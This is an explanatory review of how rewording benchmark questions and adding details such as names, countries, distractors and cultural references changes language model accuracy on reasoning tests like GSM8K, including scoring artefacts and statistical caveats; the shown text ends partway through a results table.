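# How wording and added detail change language model answers on reasoning questions, and how to vary detail systematically

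## What is the difference between rewording a question and adding detail to it?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. It is trained on a very large body of writing and continues or answers the text a user supplies, called the prompt. Researchers usually measure how well a model reasons by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. One widely used benchmark is GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school arithmetic word problems. The usual score is accuracy, which *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes as "the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items". An item is one question with one correct answer, and a version is any particular text of that question.

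Most benchmarks contain one version of each item, so the score doesn't show how a model would do on other versions. Because users make typos and phrase the same question in many ways, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, rewrote standard benchmark questions without changing their answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it stands for. If a model solves a problem about Emma and reliably fails the same problem about Amara, part of its arithmetic score measures something other than arithmetic. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, also note that GSM8K questions and their derivatives keep turning up in training data, so a model may reproduce an answer without working it out. A new version of an item makes it harder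 to answer from memory.

The basic idea comes from metamorphic testing, a method of testing software. Testers often don't know what a program's correct output is, but they do know how two of its outputs should relate. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a program that labels text as positive or negative, where swapping a word for a suitable synonym should not change the label. For a reasoning question, the expected relation is that every version gets the same answer. A model can meet this test by giving the same wrong number every time, so it makes sense to score each version against the correct answer as well.

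### One item in eight versions

One example is the question "A clerk packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. How many pens are left?" The clerk packs 7 × 12 = 84 pens and removes 9, which leaves 75. Every version in the table has the same answer.

| Version | Text | What it states that the base does not |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A clerk packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. How many pens are left? | – |
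| Reworded | After filling 7 boxes with 12 pens apiece, a clerk takes out 9 pens. How many pens remain? | Nothing |
| Name added | Emma, a clerk, packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. How many pens are left? | The clerk's name |
| Name substituted | Amara, a clerk, packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. How many pens are left? | A different name in the same place |
| Country added | A clerk in Kenya packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. How many pens are left? | A location |
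| Irrelevant sentence added | A clerk packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. A colleague packs 5 boxes of pencils. How many pens are left? | What the colleague does |
| Short story | It is Friday evening and rain is falling on the stockroom roof. A clerk packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. A radio is playing. How many pens are left? | Day, weather, place, radio |
| Helpful instruction added | A clerk packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. How many pens are left? Find the total number of pens packed before you subtract. | A method |

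A **wording change** alters a question's phrasing or format but keeps the facts the same. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) sets strict rules for a model that writes paraphrases. The model may not add information or alter any entity, place, time, number or relationship, so it can change only word order, sentence structure and style. Format changes include typos, extra spaces, changes of letter case and alternative ways of writing a date, all of which appear in *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of 68 small text edits.

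An **added detail** is a fact that the base version did not state, such as Emma's name, Kenya, the pencils or the rain. A **substituted detail** replaces another detail of the same kind, as when the name Emma is changed to Amara. Amara's name is a substituted detail compared with the Emma version, but an added detail compared with the base version.

Substitution can make the facts of a problem quite different without changing the calculation. For example, Singh and colleagues keep all the numbers of a problem and replace its subject, so that a plague infecting people becomes a rumour spreading among them. Changing the numbers makes a different item because the answer changes too, as when changing 12 pens to 14 changes the answer to 89.

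Research papers often group wording changes with changes of detail. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) applies two edits to GSM8K problems, replacing the characters' names and rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars", and calls both meaning-preserving. But replacing Emma with Amara changes who the problem is about, while rewriting the amount changes no facts. *AgentDiff* (2026) classifies edits by the part of the text they change, so it counts inserting an irrelevant passage as a presentation change, along with changes to spacing and letter case. These groupings are reasonable for their own purposes, but an average over "meaning-preserving changes" may combine edits that add facts with edits that don't, so readers need the list of edits to interpret the average.

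Added details differ in what they do for someone trying to solve the problem. An **incidental detail** leaves the correct answer unchanged and plays no part in reaching it. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. One prompt states that John is the father of Tina and asks the model to complete "Tina is the daughter of". A second prompt is identical except that it opens with "John likes singing", which has no bearing on whose daughter Tina is.

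A **distractor** is an added irrelevant statement that a reader could mistake for part of the problem. The pencils are a distractor because they come in boxes and have a number attached, but the rain is not. In *GSM-Plus*, a set of eight altered versions of each GSM8K test question, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) build distractors the same way, from useless sentences that share the problem's topic and contain numbers. *DIMSUM* (2025) divides irrelevant information into background, which sets the stage or says more about something in the story, and information with no connection to the story, such as the shoe size of a character's brother. The Friday evening in the stockroom is background, while a shoe size in the pen question would be a little odd and might make a reader wonder why it was there.

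A **task-relevant detail** is added information that helps to define or solve the task. "Find the total number of pens packed before you subtract" helps to solve it, while "Count only the pens still in the boxes" would help to define it. Neither changes the answer, so a detail that leaves the answer unchanged is not necessarily incidental. *EXCISE* (2026) inserts distracting sentences into medical exam questions. Two reviewers from a medical school checked a random sample of 100 questions, judging whether each inserted sentence changed which option was correct and whether a clinician would use it as evidence. The second question is useful here because it can identify details that help to solve the task without changing the answer. For example, adding "A colleague recounts the pens in the boxes and finds 75" would leave the correct answer at 75 but give it away.

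### Where the borders blur

Adding a name to a question also changes its length and sentence structure. "Emma, a clerk, packs" has one more word than "A clerk packs", two more commas and a different opening. If a model gets the base question right and the Emma version wrong, the cause could be the name, the sentence structure or the extra length. Replacing Emma with Amara avoids most of this problem, although the two names may still split into different numbers of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The short story makes the cause even harder to identify because it adds several details at once and moves the question further from the start of the prompt.

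Some so-called rewordings add facts. In *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems hard for people, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) describe a problem in which Mary owns two of five marbles and the question is how many John owns. The reworded version adds "The rest belong to John." This rules out the possibility that some marbles belong to a third child, which the original leaves open, although most readers would have assumed that John owned the rest. The added sentence is a task-relevant detail, so any improvement that results from it is not evidence about phrasing.

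An added detail can also imply something the question doesn't state. Naming a country has no effect on a count of pens, but it can matter if each pen costs 2 and the question is what the remaining pens are worth. "A clerk in Japan" then suggests the answer is 150 yen, though the base version named no currency. If the price is "$2" and the clerk is in Mexico, the reader has to decide between dollars and pesos, because both use the same sign. Whether a country is incidental therefore depends on the question, so an experimenter cannot decide this once for a whole benchmark.

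A subtler difficulty is that readers expect stated facts to matter. Daroczy and colleagues observe that textbooks implicitly teach pupils to treat every number in a word problem as relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 re-run of an earlier test with distractors, makes a similar argument about models, on the grounds that a questioner would have little reason to mention a fact that had no bearing on the calculation. If the running example also said "Four of the pens have dried out", a sensible person might leave the dry pens out of the count. The answer would then be 71, or between 71 and 75 if some of the dry pens were among the nine removed. An ambiguous distractor like this tests how a reader interprets the question as much as whether the reader can do the sum.

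Some added statements can't be recognised as irrelevant until the solver works through them. In one *GSM-Plus* problem, Janet sells the eggs that remain after breakfast and baking. In the distractor, she feeds two eggs to her parrot and then receives two replacements from a neighbour. The answer doesn't change, because −2 + 2 = 0, but a solver has to do that calculation to know it. The added sentence therefore creates an extra step, and I would hesitate to call it incidental in the way that John's singing is.

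Personas and emotional framing, such as opening a prompt with "I'm really eager to know", may add nothing to the task. Tran still accepts that a judge comparing the prompt with and without such a frame can reasonably decide that the message has changed. The frame changes the situation of the person asking but not the facts of the problem, so it seems safest to count it as an added detail about the asker.

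### What "the answer should not change" requires

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, define a meaning-preserving change compactly. Write p for a problem and τ(p) for its changed version. For every solution s:

s is correct for p ⇔ s is correct for τ(p)

In practice this comes to three conditions: the same correct answer, no new ambiguity and no missing information.

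Adding that the clerk "then puts 2 of them back" violates the same-answer condition, because it changes the answer from 75 to 77. Ambiguity is easier to overlook. If the word "each" is deleted, the clerk "packs 7 boxes with 12 pens, then removes 9 pens". A reader could equally take this to mean 12 pens per box, which gives 75, or 12 pens in all, which gives 3. The two versions are not equivalent, because 3 is a defensible answer to the new version but a wrong answer to the base. Romanou and colleagues report edge cases of this sort, where an edit dropped "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities, or split the phrase "greater than".

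A new detail can also expose an ambiguity that was already in the base question. Readers are unlikely to misread "How many pens are left?", which means left in the boxes. But if the clerk removes 9 pens "and lays them on the desk", a literal-minded reader might point out that all 84 pens are still in the room.

A new version of a question is not equivalent to the original if it leaves out necessary information. If the clerk "packs 7 boxes with pens, then removes 9 pens", the answer 75 no longer follows, because the text doesn't say how many pens are in each box. Li and colleagues deliberately delete a necessary statement to test whether a model points out that information is missing. This is a good test, but such versions don't belong with the harmless changes because the correct response is different. Shortening a question is more likely to remove necessary information than lengthening it.

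None of this is easy to guarantee at scale. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write their altered questions, some of its "distractors" affected the answer. It also made changes beyond the one requested, produced invalid questions and sometimes raised the difficulty above school level, so human annotators reviewed every version. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a more controlled method in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They inserted one sentence from a prepared pattern into the unchanged base problem, then checked by hand that the sentence was acceptable English and did not change the standard solution.

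A version that passes can still be odd. In their opening example, Jessica is 24 and Claire is 18, and the inserted sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. He was therefore 12 then and is 32 now, so he became a father at 14. The answer to the question about Jessica's age is still 24, but a careful reader who worked this out might start to doubt the other numbers.

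The three conditions also don't limit how difficult the wording can be. "Harmless" describes the correct answer, so a harmless change may still make the question harder to read. The paraphrasing instructions in *Hallucination-R1* suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language while keeping the meaning the same. A version of the pen question in that style could satisfy every condition and still confuse a person reading quickly.

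## How much does rewording alone change accuracy?

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems, but 87% after someone adds a country to each. To interpret this drop of 3 percentage points, we need to know how much the score changes when the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. If ordinary rewording also changes the score by 3 points, adding the country may have had no effect.

Published figures for the effect of rewording on accuracy range from zero to more than 40 points. Much of this range comes from differences in how heavily the questions were edited and how a program graded the answers. For most of the strong recent models tested, a clean paraphrase changes average accuracy very little.

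### The size of the effect by kind of change

The broadest measurement is Brittlebench, in which Romanou and colleagues applied 15 edits to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple choice: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (math word problems), LogiQA (logical reading comprehension) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are GSM8K and HumanEval (programming tasks). The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and GPT-5 from OpenAI, both released in 2025, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These six are from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and have 4 to 70 billion parameters.

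The edits fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes** are typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation and runs of extra spaces.
- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Paraphrasing** has GPT-4o rewrite the question with new vocabulary, with new syntax or freely.
- **Augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase, so it adds detail and isn't pure rewording.

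Some of the word-level edits add more errors than most people make when typing. The default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, except in equations.

The table shows how many points each group of edits lowered accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. "Worst" is the largest drop from any one edit in the group, and "mean" is the average drop across all its edits. A negative number means accuracy improved.

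| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5, worst | Claude Opus 4.5, mean | GPT-5, worst | GPT-5, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.49 | 3.22 | 9.32 | 5.53 |
| Padding | 1.87 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | 1.56 | 1.04 | 4.75 | 4.28 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.38 | 0.13 | 5.66 | 5.01 |

Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop in accuracy within each group of edits as their main result. This makes sense for measuring how badly a model can do, but the largest of several noisy drops will usually be above zero even if none of the edits matters. In the padding group, for example, adding quotation marks lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.87 points, while adding spaces and line breaks raised it by 1.46 and 1.00 points. Padding therefore looks harmful if judged by the largest drop, even though the mean change is close to zero. The word-level group is also more likely to show a large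 drop by chance, because it contains six edits and the other groups contain three each.

Claude and GPT-5, the two commercial models, differ most on paraphrasing. Each of the three kinds of paraphrase changed Claude's accuracy by less than half a point. They lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 4.83, 5.66 and 4.55 points, so its worst drop is close to its mean drop of 5.01 points.

However, it would be risky to assume that a paraphrase normally lowers GPT-5's accuracy by 5 points. Ten of the 15 edits lowered it by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, including edits as different as adding a persona (4.01) and putting spaces around punctuation (3.68). Such similar losses suggest one shared cause in the set-up rather than ten separate weaknesses, although Romanou and colleagues don't test this. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting in which it does very little hidden working before it answers.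 It scored 73.97% on the unedited questions, below the 78.50% of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The 95% confidence interval for the loss from its worst paraphrase runs from 0.69 to 12.35 points, compared with 0.00 to 1.49 for Claude. These intervals come from resampling the six benchmarks, so they measure how much the effect depends on the choice of benchmark, not how much it varies between repeat runs.

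### Separating hard questions from fragile ones

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a version correctly and 0 when it doesn't. The variance of Y over all items and versions splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance across items of each item's average score over its versions. It is large when some items are reliably easy and others reliably hard. V_prompt is the variance in score among the versions of one item, averaged over the items. It is large when the model gets some versions of an item right and others wrong.

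Suppose a model answers four items in four wordings each. It gets one item right every time, one wrong every time, and each of the other two right in two of the four wordings. Overall accuracy is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between wordings is 0 for each of the first two items and 0.25 for each of the other two. V_prompt is the average of these four values, 0.125, and V_item is the remaining 0.125, so wording accounts for half of the total variance.

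Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than roughly 25% for the commercial models. It accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA, but differences between items accounted for a larger share than wording on MathQA, LogiQA, ARC and TruthfulQA.

These are shares of the total variance, which can be small. A model with 95% accuracy has a total variance of only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so a prompt share of 25% is about 0.012. The share also depends on the edits, and harsher ones would raise it without any change in the model.

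A more serious limit is that Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model solves an item 70% of the time in every wording, its results for that item will have a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. None of that variance is due to wording, but with single runs all of it counts towards V_prompt. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their prompt component an upper bound. The problem should be smaller for Claude, which they ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness. Separating the effect of wording from random variation requires running each version several times and using a statistical model with a term for each source.

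### When the scoring is at fault

A scoring program can make rewording seem to change a model's accuracy when it changes only the form of the reply. Suppose a program scores the question about the clerk's pens, whose answer is 75, by reading the last number in the reply. A model might answer "How many pens are left?" with "84 − 9 = 75", which the program marks as correct. It might answer "How many of the pens remain?" with "75 of the 84 pens remain", which the program marks as wrong because the last number is 84. If the second wording produces that kind of reply one time in ten, measured accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, even though the model did the same arithmetic every time.

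Multiple-choice tests often use log-likelihood scoring, which has a different weakness. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. A model that would normally begin with "The correct answer is" may assign a low probability to all four option letters, and which letter scores slightly higher than the others may then depend on small features of the prompt.

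Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the reported sensitivity comes from such scoring in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the wording of the instructions and the layout of the options but left the question unchanged. They scored the models by the usual automatic rules and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written reply matched the correct answer.

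The scoring method sometimes greatly affected how much accuracy varied across templates. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Automatic scoring also made it hard to tell which model was better. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order, was 0.30 under log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

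A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether two answers are mathematically equal. The rank correlation was 0.96, the same as with the judge. A program should also work for arithmetic questions like the one about the pens, because a number is easy to check if the program can find it in the response.

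Better scoring didn't remove all of the sensitivity to wording. On GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, it raised the rank correlation among the same four open-weight models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human annotators also checked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. In 27% of cases overall, and 32% on MATH, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, which seems right for average accuracy but less so for individual questions.

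Unreadable answers may also have lowered some scores in Brittlebench. On multiple-choice questions, Romanou and colleagues' program reads only the letter the model puts inside an answer tag. When the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks at both ends, the smallest Llama model scored 10.67%. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer the program could read.

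The GSM8K results also look odd. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters scored 65.05% on the unedited questions and 20.47% with padding, a drop of 44.58 points. But Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured 94.2% for a Qwen 3 model of the same size on 989 unedited GSM8K questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. That is almost 30 points above the 65.05% baseline, so the 44.58-point drop isn't a reliable guide to how padding affects arithmetic.

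Failed answer extraction may also explain part of the accuracy drop for Claude Opus 4.5. In Romanou and colleagues' main results, typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces lowered its accuracy by 5.11 points on average. In a separate analysis that left out every question for which their program failed to extract an answer, the same edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so extraction may not explain the whole difference. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced the 2.79-point drop only to 2.38, so the garbled text itself appears to cause part of the drop.

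In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed that log-likelihood scoring can also favor familiar phrasing. They trained one model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back, so the training sets stated the same facts in different words. The first model scored 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation, and 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy.

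The proposed remedy, ParaEval, generates up to five paraphrases of each answer option and scores the option by the phrasing to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this scoring, the gap between the two models shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and the second model came out 1.3 points ahead on HellaSwag. The models tended to assign higher probability to short, standard terms, such as "Streak test" over "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

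Janeiro and colleagues also found that paraphrasing only the correct option, and keeping its most probable phrasing, raised accuracy on ARC by about 8 to 14 points. Part of that gain is automatic, because the correct option gets six chances at a high score while each of the other options gets one. The full method avoids this by treating every option the same way. Its results apply to tests that compare the probabilities of answer texts, and much less to tests where the model writes a number.

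### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, on written answers to reworded questions, with random sampling turned off. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks discarded those that changed the meaning. On GSM8K, average accuracy over all the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points below accuracy on the original wording. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 89.7% over all the wordings and scored 94.0% on the original.

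Some of that drop may be due to faulty paraphrases. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, they agreed that both questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. If a few percent of the paraphrases ask something slightly different, even a perfect model will lose a few points. A single bad paraphrase can't easily change the majority answer across all the wordings of a question. GPT-4.1's majority answer was correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as for the original wording. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking of the paraphrases left their conclusions unchanged, so faulty paraphrases probably don't explain the whole drop.

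Rewording can change many answers but barely change average accuracy, because the changes can cancel out. GPT-3.5's majority answer on GSM8K was correct 1.5 points more often than its answer to the original wording, but the two answers differed on 12.7% of the questions. Across all models and datasets, the highest rate of such differences was 23%.

The same is true of multiple-choice questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks. On average, a model's answer differed between wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable next token as the answer, so some of these differences may be scoring noise of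 the kind Hua and colleagues describe. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings barely changed, while Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the order of their six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The results are compatible because the first study's 34 models ranged from 24% to 87% accuracy, so most were too far apart to swap places. The second study counted any swap among its six models as a change, and some of those models had similar accuracy.

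Wording can also affect a model without changing its answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that in open-weight models a small change to the prompt template altered most of the word combinations that drive the output, even when the output stayed the same.

One flipped answer is therefore weak evidence that the added detail caused the change. A model that solves the base question but fails the version with "in Kenya" might also have failed a version that only replaced "are left" with "remain".

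### Phrases placed before the question

Advice on prompting often recommends a fixed opening phrase, such as "Take a deep breath." An informal experiment put nine such phrases, including flattery, a threat and a plea of urgency, in front of otherwise unchanged questions and tested them on six open-weight models from the gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each phrase had only one run on the accuracy benchmarks, and the results show how easily noise can be mistaken for an effect.

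All nine phrases appeared to lower accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The median change across the six models ranged from −1.2% for the threat to −6.8% for urgency. These changes are relative, so a 6.8% fall from 50% accuracy would be 3.4 points. The standard error of a single score, the typical size of its chance error, was 8.6% on the same relative scale, which is larger than any of the nine changes. Taking the median over six models reduces the noise, but comparing two scores adds to it, so even the urgency result is hard to distinguish from chance.

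All nine changes were negative, but they are not independent evidence that the phrases lower accuracy, because the experiment compared every phrase with the same baseline run. If that run scored high by chance, all nine phrases would appear to lower accuracy.

The largest change among the 27 comparisons (nine phrases on three benchmarks) was on TruthfulQA, where telling the models to write as a PhD-level expert lowered scores by 12.0%. That is about three times the 4.0% standard error of a single score there, but the largest of so many comparisons will often look impressive by chance. The result would need to be repeated before anyone relied on it.

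### What remains on recent models

Some of the best-known wording effects were measured on models that are now old. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models logic puzzles in which the order of the rules doesn't affect the conclusion. With 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo proved 96.5% of the conclusions when the rules followed the order of the proof, and between 76.0% and 84.5% in other orders. On 220 GSM8K problems with reordered sentences, its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. Chen and colleagues chose these reorderings by searching for ones that made a model fail, so this drop is larger than would be expected from random reordering. These results date from early 2024 and don't show how much wording affects current models.

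Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in this evidence in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They wrote five paraphrases for each of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science and ran every model three times. The models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a long chain of thought before the answer, and several smaller ones. Each model had to write a short program that returned a number within 5% of the correct value, which leaves much less room for misreading an answer.

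After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 16 model configurations showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the original questions and the paraphrases. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6% on the originals, so a large drop was possible. The correction makes small differences harder to detect, and the test could have missed a gap of about one percentage point. Changing the general instructions also had little effect on the strongest models. It affected weaker models mainly by changing whether their programs ran at all.

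A model can also make a mistake by ignoring a change of wording. Ran and colleagues deliberately altered one problem by changing "an east wind" to "an eastward wind". An east wind blows from the east and an eastward wind blows towards the east, so the sign of the answer changes. The model still gave the answer with the old sign in 8 of 27 runs. A model that treats all similar sentences alike will look very stable under paraphrase but fail a question like this one.

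Clean paraphrases have almost no effect on the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, and no detectable effect on GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro when a program checks a numeric answer. The exception is GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whose accuracy changes by about 5 points under scoring that depends on an answer tag. Heavy typos and garbled spacing lower Claude's accuracy by a few points, even after unreadable answers are removed. Under log-likelihood scoring, phrasing alone can change accuracy by several points, and Janeiro and colleagues also found this in open models of up to 120 billion parameters.

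The effect of rewording alone gives a rough baseline for judging added detail. If a strong model writes out a number and a reliable program checks it, most paraphrases would lower accuracy by less than 3 points, so a 3-point drop after adding a name is worth investigating. With a small older model, or with answer options scored by log-likelihood, the same drop could easily come from the wording.

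## Do names, countries and cultural references change accuracy?

Replacing the names in an arithmetic problem usually changes a strong model's average accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Replacing foods, currencies and family members as well typically lowers accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Some of that loss comes from replacements that made a problem ambiguous or hard to read, and it is unclear how much of the rest is related to culture.

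### Names compared with numbers

Later experiments follow the pattern of *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. A template for the pen question might read "[Name] packs [x] boxes with [y] pens each, then removes [z] pens." Each slot has a list or range of allowed values, and conditions rule out impossible problems, such as removing more pens than the boxes hold. A formula, here x × y − z, gives the correct answer for any allowed values.

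A program then filled the slots to make 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 questions. These formed 50 test sets, each with one version from every template. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values still gave the original answer and read ten random versions from each template. They also rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

With templates, researchers can change the names in a question and keep the numbers, or the reverse. The names included those of people, places, foods and currencies. When only the names changed, accuracy stayed fairly close to that on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more and made it vary more from one test set to the next.

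When both changed, Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering), fell from 96.0% to 92.7%. These drops are far smaller than those in GSM-NoOp, the same paper's test of irrelevant statements. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops aren't statistically significant under the assumptions of a later re-analysis.

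Accuracy varied somewhat even between test sets that differed only in names. Mirzadeh and colleagues find this concerning, because a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't make mistakes just because a name changed. But rewording alone also changes some answers, so names may have no special effect.

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to newer models and to nine languages: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. They took 248 already translated GSM8K questions and made five new versions of each. Native speakers supplied local names, so a Swahili problem about Carla could become one about Zainabu. The models ran with thinking mode off or at its lowest setting.

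The table shows average accuracy over the nine languages, in percent.

| Model | Original | New names | New names and an irrelevant sentence | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 89.2 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | not reported | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 74.2 |
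| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.2 | 79.9 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 78.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 |

Xu and colleagues give results for 17 models with only the names changed. The change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.6, with a median loss of 0.3. In their discussion of names, they quote a 1.8-point drop for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but that figure combines the effects of the names and the irrelevant sentence. The drop for names alone is 1.1 points. GPT-5 has no names-only result, so its 2.0-point drop can't be divided between the names and the sentence.

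Changing the numbers lowered accuracy by 4.0 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 13.6 points for GPT-4.1. Harder arithmetic probably explains part of the gap between changing names and changing numbers. When GPT-5.4 classified Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes on the English questions with new numbers, it found arithmetic errors in 14.8% of the answers and logic errors in 4.8%.

The effect of new names also differed between languages, which the averages don't show. New names lowered accuracy for 14 of the 17 models in English, with a median loss of 1.6 points, but raised it for 14 of the 17 in Chinese, with a median gain of 1.3 points. Accuracy may have fallen in English because the English originals are the versions most likely to be in the models' training data, so models may benefit less from memorization when a name changes. It may have risen in Chinese because translated problems often kept English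 names spelled out in the local script, and a local name may make the text more natural.

Neither explanation is complete, because local names lowered most of the stronger models' scores in French and Japanese. The drop in English is only about four questions out of 248. All the models answered the same new versions, so a few awkward ones could have lowered every score.

### Replacing foods, currencies and relatives too

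Two studies replaced many kinds of cultural reference at once. Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, adapted GSM8K for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, adapted it for India, China, Japan, Korea and a mixed African setting covering Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria. Both studies kept the questions in English and left the numbers unchanged.

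Karim and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the cultural references in each of the 1,319 test questions, and 1,198 had at least one. They sorted these references into 54 types. People's names appeared in 87.1% of the 1,198 questions, currency signs in 31.8% and foods in 11.2%. They then collected local equivalents from Wikipedia and national websites and used a script to insert them, with the same replacement each time a name recurred.

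Two of the researchers checked the references GPT-4o had marked in 130 questions. One judged that it had marked every reference correctly in 73.8% of the questions, and the other in 79.2%. A single missed reference can leave a question only partly adapted, so the team corrected the full set over several rounds.

Tomar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash mark the references and GPT-4o-mini choose the replacements. Three computer science graduate students then checked every question. All three were of Indian origin, so they could probably judge the Indian versions better than the Korean or African ones.

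Karim and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model answered every question three times, and a question counted as correct only if all three answers were right. The table shows eight of the models. The last column counts the countries for which a paired test gave a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Smallest drop (points) | Largest drop (points) | Significant drops |
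|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 0.3 (Haiti) | 1.1 (Pakistan) | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94 | 1.8 (Haiti) | 2.9 (Pakistan) | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 0.7 (Haiti) | 2.0 (Pakistan) | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92 | 1.2 (Haiti) | 3.0 (Solomon Islands) | 5 of 6 |
| Mistral Large | 92 | 1.7 (Moldova) | 4.6 (Somalia) | 6 of 6 |
| Mistral Saba | 87 | 0.3 (Pakistan) | 1.3 (Moldova) | 0 of 6 |
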